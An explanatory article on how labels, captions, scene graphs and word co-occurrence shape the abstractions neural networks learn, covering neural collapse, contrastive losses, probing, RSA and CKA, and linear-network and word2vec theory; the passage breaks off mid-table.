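# How the relational structure of training data determines which abstractions networks learn

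## Labels, captions, scene graphs and what a network learns from them

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector, a list of numbers giving the activations of its internal units. This vector is the network's *representation* of the input. Training adjusts the network until its representations serve some task, which preserves some differences between inputs and discards others. An *abstraction* is a distinction that a representation keeps across many inputs while discarding other detail. For example, "animal" covers a spaniel and a goldfish whatever their size, colour or place in the frame, and "left of" covers any two things in that arrangement.

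Some training datasets pair each photograph with one word, others with a sentence or a diagram of objects and relations, and some contain only images or only text. How far that choice changes the abstractions a network forms is an open question. People who oversee an AI system give it instructions in words like "person", "consent" or "damage", and those instructions work as intended only if the system's concepts roughly match their own. If training data shaped concepts in a predictable way, developers could anticipate a mismatch before deployment. They could also test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of learners will form roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured.

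### One photograph, five kinds of data

Take a photograph of a dog chasing a cat across a lawn. It can enter a training set in at least five ways.

| Form | What comes with the photograph | What that adds about the chase |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "dog" | Nothing, and the cat is missing too |
| Tags | "dog", "cat", "lawn", "running" | Both animals, but not which one runs after the other |
| Caption | "A dog chases a cat across a lawn" | The chase and its direction, through word order |
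| Scene graph | Objects: dog (brown), cat, lawn. Triples: (dog, chasing, cat), (cat, on, lawn) | The chase and its direction, as an explicit entry |
| Image alone | Nothing | Nothing beyond the pixels |

*Label-only data* pairs each input with one name from a fixed list. Tags are a little less restrictive. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how earlier researchers turned the titles, descriptions and hashtags of online photographs into unordered bags of words and trained networks to predict them.

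Captions describe images less consistently than the table suggests. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) contrasts captions from the MS-COCO dataset with those from the photo site Flickr. Paid annotators for MS-COCO were told to describe the important parts of each image in at least eight words, without proper names. People posting on Flickr seldom restate what anyone can see. The dog's owner would more likely caption the chase "Biscuit being Biscuit", which doesn't mention a dog, a cat or a chase.

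In a *scene graph*, the relations are explicit. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (Herzig, Mendelson and colleagues, 2023) defines a scene graph as a set of nodes and a set of edges. Each node is an object with a class name, a bounding box and attributes. Each edge is a triple (i, e, j), where e names the relation between objects i and j. A common source is *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), a set of 108,249 images built with crowd workers, with an average of 21 objects and 18 relationships per image. Such annotation is expensive, and Herzig and colleagues put Visual Genome at about a thousandth of the size of the caption collections used to train large models. Captions, running text and scene graphs all count as *relation-rich data*, because they state or imply relations.

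Image-only training data can still contain language, because photographs include shop signs and book covers. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) tested models on pictures of written words. Two versions of DINOv3, a model trained only on images, shared on average 12–14% of each word's ten nearest neighbours with text-only models, as measured by a mutual nearest-neighbour score. Vision models with no detectable encoding of word meaning shared at most 5%.

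### Scene relations and concept relations

The triple (dog, chasing, cat) is a *scene relation* because it holds between two things in one example, and the next photograph may show the reverse. Dogs and cats are also both animals, look more like each other than like a bus, and turn up in the same houses. These are *concept relations*, which are visible only across a whole dataset. Visual Genome contains both kinds. Its edges record scene relations, and its creators added concept relations by hand when they mapped every object name to WordNet, a lexical database that files "man" under "person".

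"Relational structure" can mean the relations that individual examples state, such as who is chasing whom, or concept relations, such as the similarity between dogs and cats, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Suppose someone swapped the chaser and the chased in a random half of the captions about chases. "Dog" and "cat" would still occur together exactly as often, and a network could still learn that they are similar animals, but the captions would no longer be any guide to who was chasing whom. Bare labels state no relations, but a collection of labelled photographs still carries concept relations, because pictures of wolves resemble pictures of huskies whatever their labels.

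### What each training method rewards

A network learns from data only by adjusting its weights in small steps to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its output is. A feature of the data therefore shapes the network only if it helps lower the loss.

An image classifier has an encoder, which produces the representation, and a final linear layer, which turns the representation into a probability for each category. Its loss is −log p(correct label), so for a picture labeled "dog", the loss falls as the probability of "dog" rises. Any feature that separates dogs from the other categories helps lower the loss. If the picture shows a dog chasing a cat, the cat helps only if cats often appear in pictures labeled "dog", and the chase hardly helps at all. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, criticize such labels for often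 reducing a rich image to a single concept from a few thousand.

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet, replaces the list with a matching task. One encoder handles images, another handles text, and both map into a shared space. At each step the model receives N images and their N captions (N was 32,768) and computes the cosine similarity of all N × N pairings. The loss falls when the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. For an image with representation z and true caption z₊, it is

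$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_+)/\tau)}{\sum_{n}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_n)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over every caption in the batch and τ, the temperature, sets how much the closest competitors count. A mirror-image term starts from each caption and looks for its image. This is *contrastive learning*: it pulls matched pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart.

The contrastive loss rewards features that distinguish an image's caption from the other 32,767 in the batch. A batch will rarely contain both "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog", so detecting a dog, a cat and some running is usually enough to find the match, and learning which animal is chasing the other barely reduces the loss. Earlier experiments by Radford and colleagues are consistent with this. They first trained a network to predict captions word for word, and it learned to recognise the categories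 of ImageNet, the standard labelled image collection, three times more slowly than one that predicted an unordered bag of words. Replacing bag-of-words prediction with the contrastive loss made this learning another four times faster. These comparisons measured recognition of object categories, for which word order is not much use.

Self-supervised image models use no text. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), has nearly the same loss as CLIP, but it matches two altered copies of an image instead of an image and its caption. The alterations crop the image, shift its colours and blur it. The network lowers its loss by discarding what the alterations change and keeping what they preserve. Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, so without the colour shifts a network could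 match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. The choice of alterations therefore partly determines which abstractions the network forms.

DINO (Caron et al.) drops the comparison with other images. A student network receives large and small crops of a picture, while a teacher network, whose weights are a slow moving average of the student's, receives only the large ones. The student learns to match the teacher's output distribution by minimizing −Σ P_teacher log P_student. A crop of the cat's tail must produce nearly the same output as a view of most of the chase, so the loss favors features that connect a part to its scene.

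*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *masked autoencoder*, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of an image, typically 75% of them. The loss is the squared error in the hidden pixels. Texture, shape and layout all help the network predict those pixels. Recognizing that the image shows a dog helps only to the extent that it improves the predictions.

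A next-word predictor, the basis of language models such as GPT, learns from text without images. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over the text. After "The dog chased the", "cat" should get a higher probability than "bus". Whether the cat or the dog is up a tree in the next sentence depends on who chased whom, so using word order and grammatical role directly lowers the loss. So does learning how concepts are related, because words that occur in similar contexts call for similar predictions.

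### Probes, RSA and CKA

A *linear probe* is the simplest way to find out which distinctions a trained network's representations keep. Researchers freeze the network, collect its representation h of many inputs, and fit a linear function Wh + b that predicts some property, such as whether the picture contains a cat. High accuracy on new inputs means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property.

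Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because it can depend on the training setup and the layer probed. He and colleagues varied the depth of their masked autoencoder's decoder, which they discard after training. Using one decoder block instead of eight lowered linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 73.5% to 65.5%, but accuracy after retraining the whole network only fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. Chen and colleagues used small nonlinear probes to predict an image's rotation from a SimCLR network. Accuracy was 67.6% just before the network's last few layers and 25.6% after them, compared with 25% for guessing.

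A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this as a main limitation and cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that didn't help with the network's original task. A probe can also memorise its training examples. Researchers check for this by fitting the same probe to randomised labels and measuring how much its accuracy drops.

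Probing requires someone to name the property in advance. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) does not. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it for neuroscience, where it is unclear which unit of a model corresponds to which recording site in a brain. RSA compares distances instead of units. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, lay out the procedure: for each system, compute the distance between the representations of every pair of items, then correlate the two sets of distances, preferably by rank:

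$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(d_A(i,j),\, d_B(i,j)\big)$$

Suppose three networks each receive pictures of a dog, a cat and a bus. Network A has two units and gives dog (0, 0), cat (0, 3) and bus (4, 0). Network B has three units and gives dog (0, 0, 0), cat (1, 2, 2) and bus (−6, 2, 3). Network C gives dog (3, 0), cat (0, 4) and bus (0, 0), perhaps because the dog and the bus are the same colour. The straight-line distances are:

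| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| dog–bus | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| cat–bus | 5 | 7.1 | 4 |

The distances, ranked from smallest to largest, have ranks 1, 2, 3 in both A and B, so their rank correlation is 1, even though the two networks have different numbers of units. In C the ranks are 3, 1, 2. These differ from A's ranks by 2, 1 and 1, and the squared differences add up to 6, so Spearman's formula gives a correlation between A and C of 1 − (6 × 6)/(3 × 8) = −0.5.

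*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of networks, works from dot products. Let X and Y hold two networks' representations of the same items, one row per item, with every column shifted to a mean of zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

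where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation leaves it unchanged. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures of its kind.

CKA has a known bias toward the directions with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula as a sum over the principal directions of X and Y, in which each overlap counts in proportion to the variance along both directions. Two networks can therefore disagree about many fine distinctions without much effect on the score. For the three pictures above, CKA is 0.94 between A and B and 0.65 between A and C, even though A and C have an RSA of −0.5. These scores are high partly because three items is very few. CKA can also hide differences between real models.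 In the experiment on written words, a masked autoencoder reached a CKA of 0.54 with SigLIP 2, a caption-trained encoder in the style of CLIP, while the largest DINOv3 reached 0.48. The autoencoder had learned no word meaning, and *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* attributes the agreement largely to the shapes of the words.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Comparing an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier with the original CLIP can't show what captions contribute, because the two models also differ in the amount of data, the distribution of images and the loss. The classifier is trained on 1.28 million photographs from a curated collection, while CLIP is trained on 400 million image–text pairs from a web crawl. Recent models are also poorly matched. DINOv3 uses 1.7 billion images and SigLIP 2 uses 10 billion captioned images, according to *M3Ret* (2025). SigLIP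 2 also combines image–text matching with captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), so comparing it with DINOv3 varies both the data and the objective. *DINOv3* (2025) makes that comparison using the strongest available version of each rival, which is sensible for choosing a model but doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

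Architecture is the fourth confound, and it can't be fully controlled. Santurkar and colleagues trained SimCLR and CLIP on the same images, with the same image encoder and the same image alterations. Matching the alterations mattered, because CLIP's average accuracy on new tasks fell by 10% when it used only its usual resizing and cropping. But CLIP still needed a different kind of encoder for text, and it was still trained with half as many false matches as SimCLR.

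The amount of information per example may be the hardest thing to equalise. One label out of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), and a sentence can carry several times that. Kaiming He and colleagues similarly argue that raw text is dense with meaning, whereas in raw images a missing patch can often be filled in from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene. So if captions produce different abstractions from labels, the cause might be the relations in the captions, or just the fact that the caption mentions the cat. One natural control is a list of the caption's words in no particular order, which removes the information about who is chasing whom and keeps almost everything else.

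## Theory: what labels, shared attributes and captions make a network keep

Mathematical models avoid these confounds because their builders decide exactly what the data contain. However, the models rely on simplifying assumptions that real networks meet only in part. Theorists have worked out what a network should learn from labels, lists of attributes and captions, and researchers have checked parts of each answer on trained networks.

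### Why labels space all classes equally

An image classifier can classify every training image correctly long before its loss reaches zero, because −log p(correct label) keeps falling as the probability rises from 0.9 towards 1. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues past that point. They trained 480 networks of three standard architectures on seven image collections, with equal numbers of images per class, and measured the representations just before the final linear layer.

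Representations of images in the same class converged on the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, converged to equal lengths, with equal angles between every pair. The classifier's weights lined up with the class means, so the network came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern *neural collapse*.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Let m₁, …, m_K be the centred means of K classes, rescaled to length 1. Because they are centred, they sum to zero, and because the angles are equal, every pair has the same cosine c. Therefore

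$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k m_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron in which every pair has a cosine of −1/3. If the four classes are dog, wolf, cat and truck, then dog is exactly as far from wolf as it is from truck. Because all the distances are equal, the class means carry no information about how the concepts are related, and RSA would have no differences in distance to compare.

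The labels themselves have this symmetry. Training code represents each label as a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else, so the loss penalizes mistaking a dog for a wolf as much as mistaking it for a truck. Most proofs of neural collapse also treat each training image's representation as a free variable that the network can place anywhere. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that this makes the images irrelevant to the result.

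The arrangement the proofs predict also depends on the constraints or regularisation, the model of the features and, where classes are unbalanced, their sizes, as *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analysed one-hot labels with a squared-error loss. As they increased the penalty on the classifier's bias term, the class means, measured from the origin instead of their common centre, changed from the tetrahedron-like arrangement to one with every pair at right angles. In both arrangements, dog is as far from wolf as from truck.

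Papers disagree about how closely ordinary networks approach this state. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes it as the global minimum of the usual loss on balanced classes, but adds that standard training doesn't enforce it. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports collapse on training images but not on test images. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that inspecting the feature layers of deep networks doesn't support the neural collapse hypothesis. The test-image result matters most here, because an abstraction is only useful if it holds for images the network hasn't seen.

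### What survives under a shared label

Yang and colleagues separated the influence of the labels from that of the images by giving dissimilar images the same label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs of unrelated classes, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. A network trained on these five labels formed five tight, equally spaced clusters, as neural collapse predicts. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

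To measure how much information remained, Yang and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm inside each of the five clusters and trained a linear probe on the groups it found. The probe sorted test images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

They also did the reverse, randomly splitting each class in two to get 20 labels, so that the halves had no systematic visible difference. The network first formed ten clusters and only later separated the halves. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

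A network is more likely to keep classes distinct under a shared label when their images look different. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100's 20 official superclasses, which group similar things. Bicycles became entangled with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, though bicycles and motorcycles stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers merged the same classes at random instead, the network separated them much better. A broad label is therefore riskiest when it covers things that look alike but differ in importance, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms. Architecture also matters. In the experiment with five merged labels, the finer clusters appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design.

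### When labels reveal the underlying factors

A network trained on class labels can learn properties that the labels don't describe. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove this for a simple model of how images are generated. Each image comes from a hidden vector z of length 1, whose d coordinates are factors such as size and position, and different values of z produce different images. Each class c has a central vector v_c, and the z values of its images are distributed around v_c with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter class.

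They prove that if a network reaches the lowest possible classification loss on this whole distribution of images, and the classes are varied enough, then its representation f(x) is a linear function of z. A linear probe can therefore recover every factor.

The reasoning is short. The best possible classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the image. When classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class c against class a are κ(v_c − v_a)·z. The network computes its own log-odds as β(w_c − w_a)·f(x), where w_c is its weight vector for class c and β is a learned scale. At the optimum the two must match:

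$$\beta\,(w_c - w_a)\cdot f(x) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_a)\cdot z \quad \text{for every class } c$$

If the differences v_c − v_a span all d dimensions, and f(x) also has d dimensions, these equations have exactly one solution for f(x), and it is linear in z. Spanning all d dimensions requires at least d + 1 classes.

The apparent conflict with neural collapse, in which everything about an image except its class disappears, comes from a difference in how certain the labels are. In the model used by Reizinger and colleagues, classes overlap, so an animal halfway between a typical dog and a typical wolf could be either. To get the probabilities right, the network has to keep track of where the animal falls between the two. A network that has memorised a finite training set assigns each image to its class with near certainty, so an image's position within the class is no longer useful.

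In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map recovered 99.8% of the variance in the factors. Recovery fell to 82.1% with 20 factors. It fell to 65.5% with five factors but much tighter classes (κ = 50 instead of 10), which fits the explanation above.

Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks to classify images from several datasets whose underlying factors were known. In Shapes 3D, which contains rendered scenes, linear predictions from the trained network had a correlation of 0.99 with the object's size and 0.93 with its orientation, compared with only 0.21 and 0.04 for predictions from raw pixels. On photographs of real objects, the trained network's correlations with horizontal and vertical position were 0.83 and 0.71.

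The evidence is weaker for ImageNet classifiers. Linear probes decoded most human-annotated factors, such as texture and shape, better than chance, but they also decoded some, such as brightness, from untrained networks. Reizinger and colleagues also concede that the annotations are probably not the true factors behind the images.

The theorem is about what a probe can read, and implies little about the distances between representations. A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a network could make every factor readable and still place dog as far from wolf as from truck.

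The theorem also assumes that the classes differ along every factor. Suppose one factor records whether the dog in a picture is chasing or being chased. If no label depends on this factor, all the class centres have the same value for it, the class probabilities don't change with it, and representing it wouldn't lower the loss. More photographs with the same labels wouldn't change this, but new labels such as "dog chasing" and "dog being chased" could.

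### Shared attributes put broad distinctions first

Lists of items' attributes show how concepts are related, even when no entry states a relation. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out exactly how a simple network learns from such lists. The network receives an item x and predicts its attributes as ŷ = W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are weight matrices. Because the network is linear, its two layers can't compute anything that one couldn't, but the extra layer changes the order in which it learns.

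Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A slightly enlarged version of their example has seven attributes:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

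Counting the attributes that each pair of items has in common gives the overlap matrix, with rows and columns in the same order:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The canary shares two attributes with the salmon and one with the oak. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the patterns, or *modes*, that the network learns, and their eigenvalues determine the order. Each mode's strength s is the square root of its eigenvalue. A mode takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to learn, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the mode's small starting strength. With ε = 0.01 and the data rescaled so that these strengths apply directly, the times are:

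| Mode (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | What it captures | Eigenvalue | Strength s | Learning time (units of τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | What all four share | 7 | 2.65 | 2.1 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Animals against plants | 3 | 1.73 | 3.0 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Canary against salmon | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Oak against rose | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |

The network separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon, although no attribute is called "animal". In between, it makes characteristic mistakes. When it has learned only the first two modes, it predicts 0.5 for whether the salmon flies, because its output for the salmon is the average for the animals. The prediction returns to 0 when the network learns to tell the two animals apart. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

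The hierarchy is still present in the hidden layer at the end of training, where the canary is at a distance of 1.41 from the salmon and 1.65 from the oak.

If bare names replace the attributes, each item's output is a one-hot label. No two items share anything, so the overlap matrix is the identity and all four eigenvalues are 1. The network learns every distinction at the same time, and every pair of items ends up 1.41 apart. The four representations have pairwise cosines of −1/3 when measured from their common centre, as in neural collapse.

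Saxe and colleagues prove that broad distinctions are learned first in a family of tree-structured datasets, in which attributes pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate. A network with only one layer of weights learns all the modes at nearly the same time, so the effect requires depth. The same mathematics covers items arranged in rings, grids and orderings. Theories of word co-occurrence analyse a similar matrix for text.

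The theory also gives a threshold for learning a category at all. Suppose a category covers K_o of N_o items and K_f of N_f attributes. Its attributes occur in its members with probability p, and everything else occurs with a lower background probability q. Its *coherence* is

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

The network learns nothing about a category whose coherence is 1 or less. When the first fraction equals 1, a category of 40 items with 40 attributes, in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 attributes, has a coherence of about 1.26, just above this threshold. If the data recorded only half as many attributes for the category, it would fall below the threshold. This kind of network can therefore fail to learn a concept because the data record too few attributes of its members, even if every member appears.

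Saxe and colleagues prove that two of these networks trained on the same data have identical patterns of similarity between items, provided each solves the task with the smallest possible weights. Networks that start from small random weights come close to this solution. Networks that start from large ones can learn the same attributes perfectly and still organise the items differently. This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because, even in this very simple setting, the abstractions depend on how the network learns as well as on the data.

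### Photographs supply some of the missing relations

ImageNet classifiers also learn broad categories first, even though their labels favour no hierarchy. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, trained four kinds of network on ImageNet's labels and converted each prediction into a broader category from the WordNet hierarchy. Accuracy on the broad categories neared its maximum within the first few passes through the data. As a control, they randomly grouped the same classes into sets of the same sizes, and accuracy on those groups rose no faster than on the individual classes. Late in training, the networks moved towards neural collapse, which Malashin and colleagues interpret as removing these category relations from the last layer.

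The order must come from the photographs. In the four-item example, the inputs are arbitrary codes with no resemblance. When the inputs are pictures, a linear network learns from the correlation between each label and the pixels, which amounts to the average picture of the class. The average pictures of two cat breeds overlap much more than those of a cat and a truck, so the broad split is again the stronger mode. This extends the theory only informally, because the exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a later analysis, finds that correlations among inputs change a mode's final strength.

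Photographs relate classes by appearance, which often agrees with human categories. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that ImageNet classifiers' mistakes fall into groups that match WordNet, although the classifiers didn't use the hierarchy in training. But appearance can also mislead. *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval* (2018) describes a network that learned from images that pears are similar to bottles, because the two often have similar shapes and colours. A list of attributes that included "grows on trees" would easily separate them.

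None of this covers scene relations, such as which animal is chasing the other. Saxe and colleagues list "the binding of items to roles in events and situations" among the things their linear model can't capture.

### What captions omit and what they get wrong

Captions can state who is chasing whom, but they leave out most of what a picture shows, and some of what they state is wrong. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what CLIP-style training should retain from such captions. In its model, an image depends on *semantic factors*, such as shape and colour, and on image-only details, such as camera noise. The caption depends on some of these semantic factors and on text-only details, such as tone.

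Captions can omit certain factors (*selection bias*) or mention a factor but sometimes give it the wrong value (*perturbation bias*).

Cai and colleagues give an example with three factors: shape, size and colour. The image shows a large black cat, and the caption describes a red cat. The caption omits size (selection bias) and misstates colour (perturbation bias), so only shape is intact. According to their theorem, a network trained on data with these two biases learns a representation that depends only on shape.

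The theorem replaces CLIP's loss with a simpler one:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_x(x) - f_t(t)\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f_x(x)) + H(f_t(t))\big)$$

Here f_x and f_t are the image and text encoders, and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the representations spread out. The first term is lowest when each image's representation equals its caption's. If the image's representation varied with size, the caption's couldn't match it, because the caption doesn't mention size. If both varied with colour, they would differ whenever the caption gave the wrong colour. So the encoders can match every pair perfectly only by ignoring both size and colour. The entropy term stops them from giving every input the same representation and makes them use all the remaining factors.

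The result depends on several assumptions:

- The factors vary continuously, and every combination of values in their range is possible.
- Captions get factors wrong at random, whatever the image shows.
- The encoders are flexible enough to reach the global minimum of the simplified loss, which doesn't necessarily have the same minimum as CLIP's own.
- The representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are intact factors.

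Even then, the guarantee is local. A small change in an intact factor always changes the representation, but two very different values of that factor could still have the same representation.

The theorem is also implausibly strict if taken literally. A factor that is wrong in 1% of captions disappears as completely as one that is wrong in 90%, because any chance of error rules out a perfect match. Real CLIP models have hundreds of dimensions and never reach the exact minimum, so they would probably keep a factor that is rarely wrong.

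Cai and colleagues tested the idea with an ordinary contrastive loss in a simulation with ten semantic factors, varying how many the captions mentioned. When the factors were independent, a small network could predict the mentioned ones from the learned representation almost perfectly (R² near 1) and the omitted ones hardly at all (R² near 0). In separate runs, they added errors to some of the mentioned factors with probability 0.75, and those factors became similarly hard to predict. When the factors were correlated, some omitted factors became partly predictable from the rest.

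They found the same pattern in MPI3D-Complex, a set of photographs of real objects with seven known factors. They treated two factors, horizontal and vertical position, as image-only details, and wrote captions from templates that mentioned between one and five of the others. Probes predicted the mentioned factors well, but did poorly on omitted factors and on factors whose values in the captions were replaced at random with probability 0.9. These factors take discrete values, which the theorem doesn't cover.

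Another test used computer-generated scenes in which some factors influenced others. Only shape was predictable when the captions mentioned only shape. When the captions also mentioned position, the object's colour became partly predictable, because colour and position were linked.

The evidence from real captions is only suggestive. Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, for 146 concepts. The average colour concept appeared in 2.16% of captions and the average object in 1.63%, compared with 0.0003% for the average social stereotype. Two models trained on this collection recognised animals and objects better than emotions or personality traits, which captions seldom mention. Cai and colleagues point out that emotions may also be harder to see, or rarer in the images.

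The theorem also applies to relations if we treat them as factors. If captions mention a dog and a cat but never which one is chasing the other, the direction of the chase is an omitted factor, and the best representation doesn't depend on it. More images with the same kind of caption wouldn't change this, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

A probe might still seem to find the relation in a network that doesn't represent it. If dogs do most of the chasing in the training images, the probe can usually guess who is chasing whom from "dog", "cat" and "running" alone. That guess would fail on a picture of a cat chasing a dog, so a fair test needs as many pictures of cats chasing dogs as of dogs chasing cats. Mentioning the relation in captions removes this obstacle, though CLIP's actual loss still does little to make a network learn it.

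## Theory and tests on text: how word co-occurrence shapes concepts

Although captions teach a network little about relations they leave out, running text can teach relations between concepts that few of its sentences state, because related words tend to appear near each other. Several recent papers use only counts of which words occur together to derive the shape those relations take in a network's representations.

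### From counts to vectors

Choose a window, such as 16 words to either side, and count every pair of words that falls within it. The *co-occurrence probability* P_ij is the share of all these pairs that consist of words i and j. Summing P_ij over every j gives P_i, the overall frequency of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures the departure from this:

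$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

If "dog" and "leash" appear together three times as often as chance, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.10. Words that appear together exactly as often as chance have a PMI of 0, and words that never appear together have a PMI of minus infinity, which makes the matrix awkward to approximate. A normalised version avoids the infinities:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

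In the same three cases, M* is 1, 0 and −2. It lies between −2 and 2, ranks pairs in the same order as PMI, and nearly equals PMI when PMI is close to zero.

M* matters because it largely determines what word2vec learns. Word2vec, a widely used algorithm from 2013, gives each word a vector (its *embedding*) and adjusts the vectors so that words that co-occur point in similar directions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate while the vectors are still small, and found that training and results stayed very similar. With one vector per word, the approximate problem is to find a matrix W, with a row for each word and d columns, that minimises

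$$\lVert WW^\top - M^\star \rVert_F^2$$

In other words, the dot product of two words' vectors should match their entry in M*. Because M* is symmetric, it is a sum of terms λ_μ φ_μ φ_μᵀ, where the φ_μ are its eigenvectors and the λ_μ their eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. WWᵀ can contain at most d such terms, so the best approximation keeps the d largest, provided they are positive. The solution is

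$$W_{i\mu} = \sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i)$$

The embeddings are therefore the leading eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution. The model learns these directions one at a time during training, much as the linear network learned its modes in the four-item attribute example.

In real text from Wikipedia, however, M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and a model with one vector per word can't represent the negative ones. Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, so the same formula holds with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value.

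M* contains only concept relations, and its geometry depends on how the concepts vary. It contains no scene relations, because "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" add exactly the same counts.

### Analogies from independent attributes

Word2vec became famous for arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive this from a model in which every word is a list of d attributes, such as male or female and royal or common, each coded as +1 or −1. In the simplest version, attribute k multiplies the chance that two words co-occur by 1 + s_k if they share its value and by 1 − s_k if they don't. The attributes act independently, so their effects multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

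$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \sum_k \log(1+s_k a_k b_k) = c + \sum_k \beta_k a_k b_k, \qquad \beta_k = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

Here a_k and b_k are the two words' values for attribute k, and c is the same for every pair. Each attribute contributes one eigenvector, and a word's coordinate along it is √β_k a_k. If s is 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, the coordinates are:

| Word | Gender | Royalty |
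|---|---|---|
| King | 0.74 | 1.05 |
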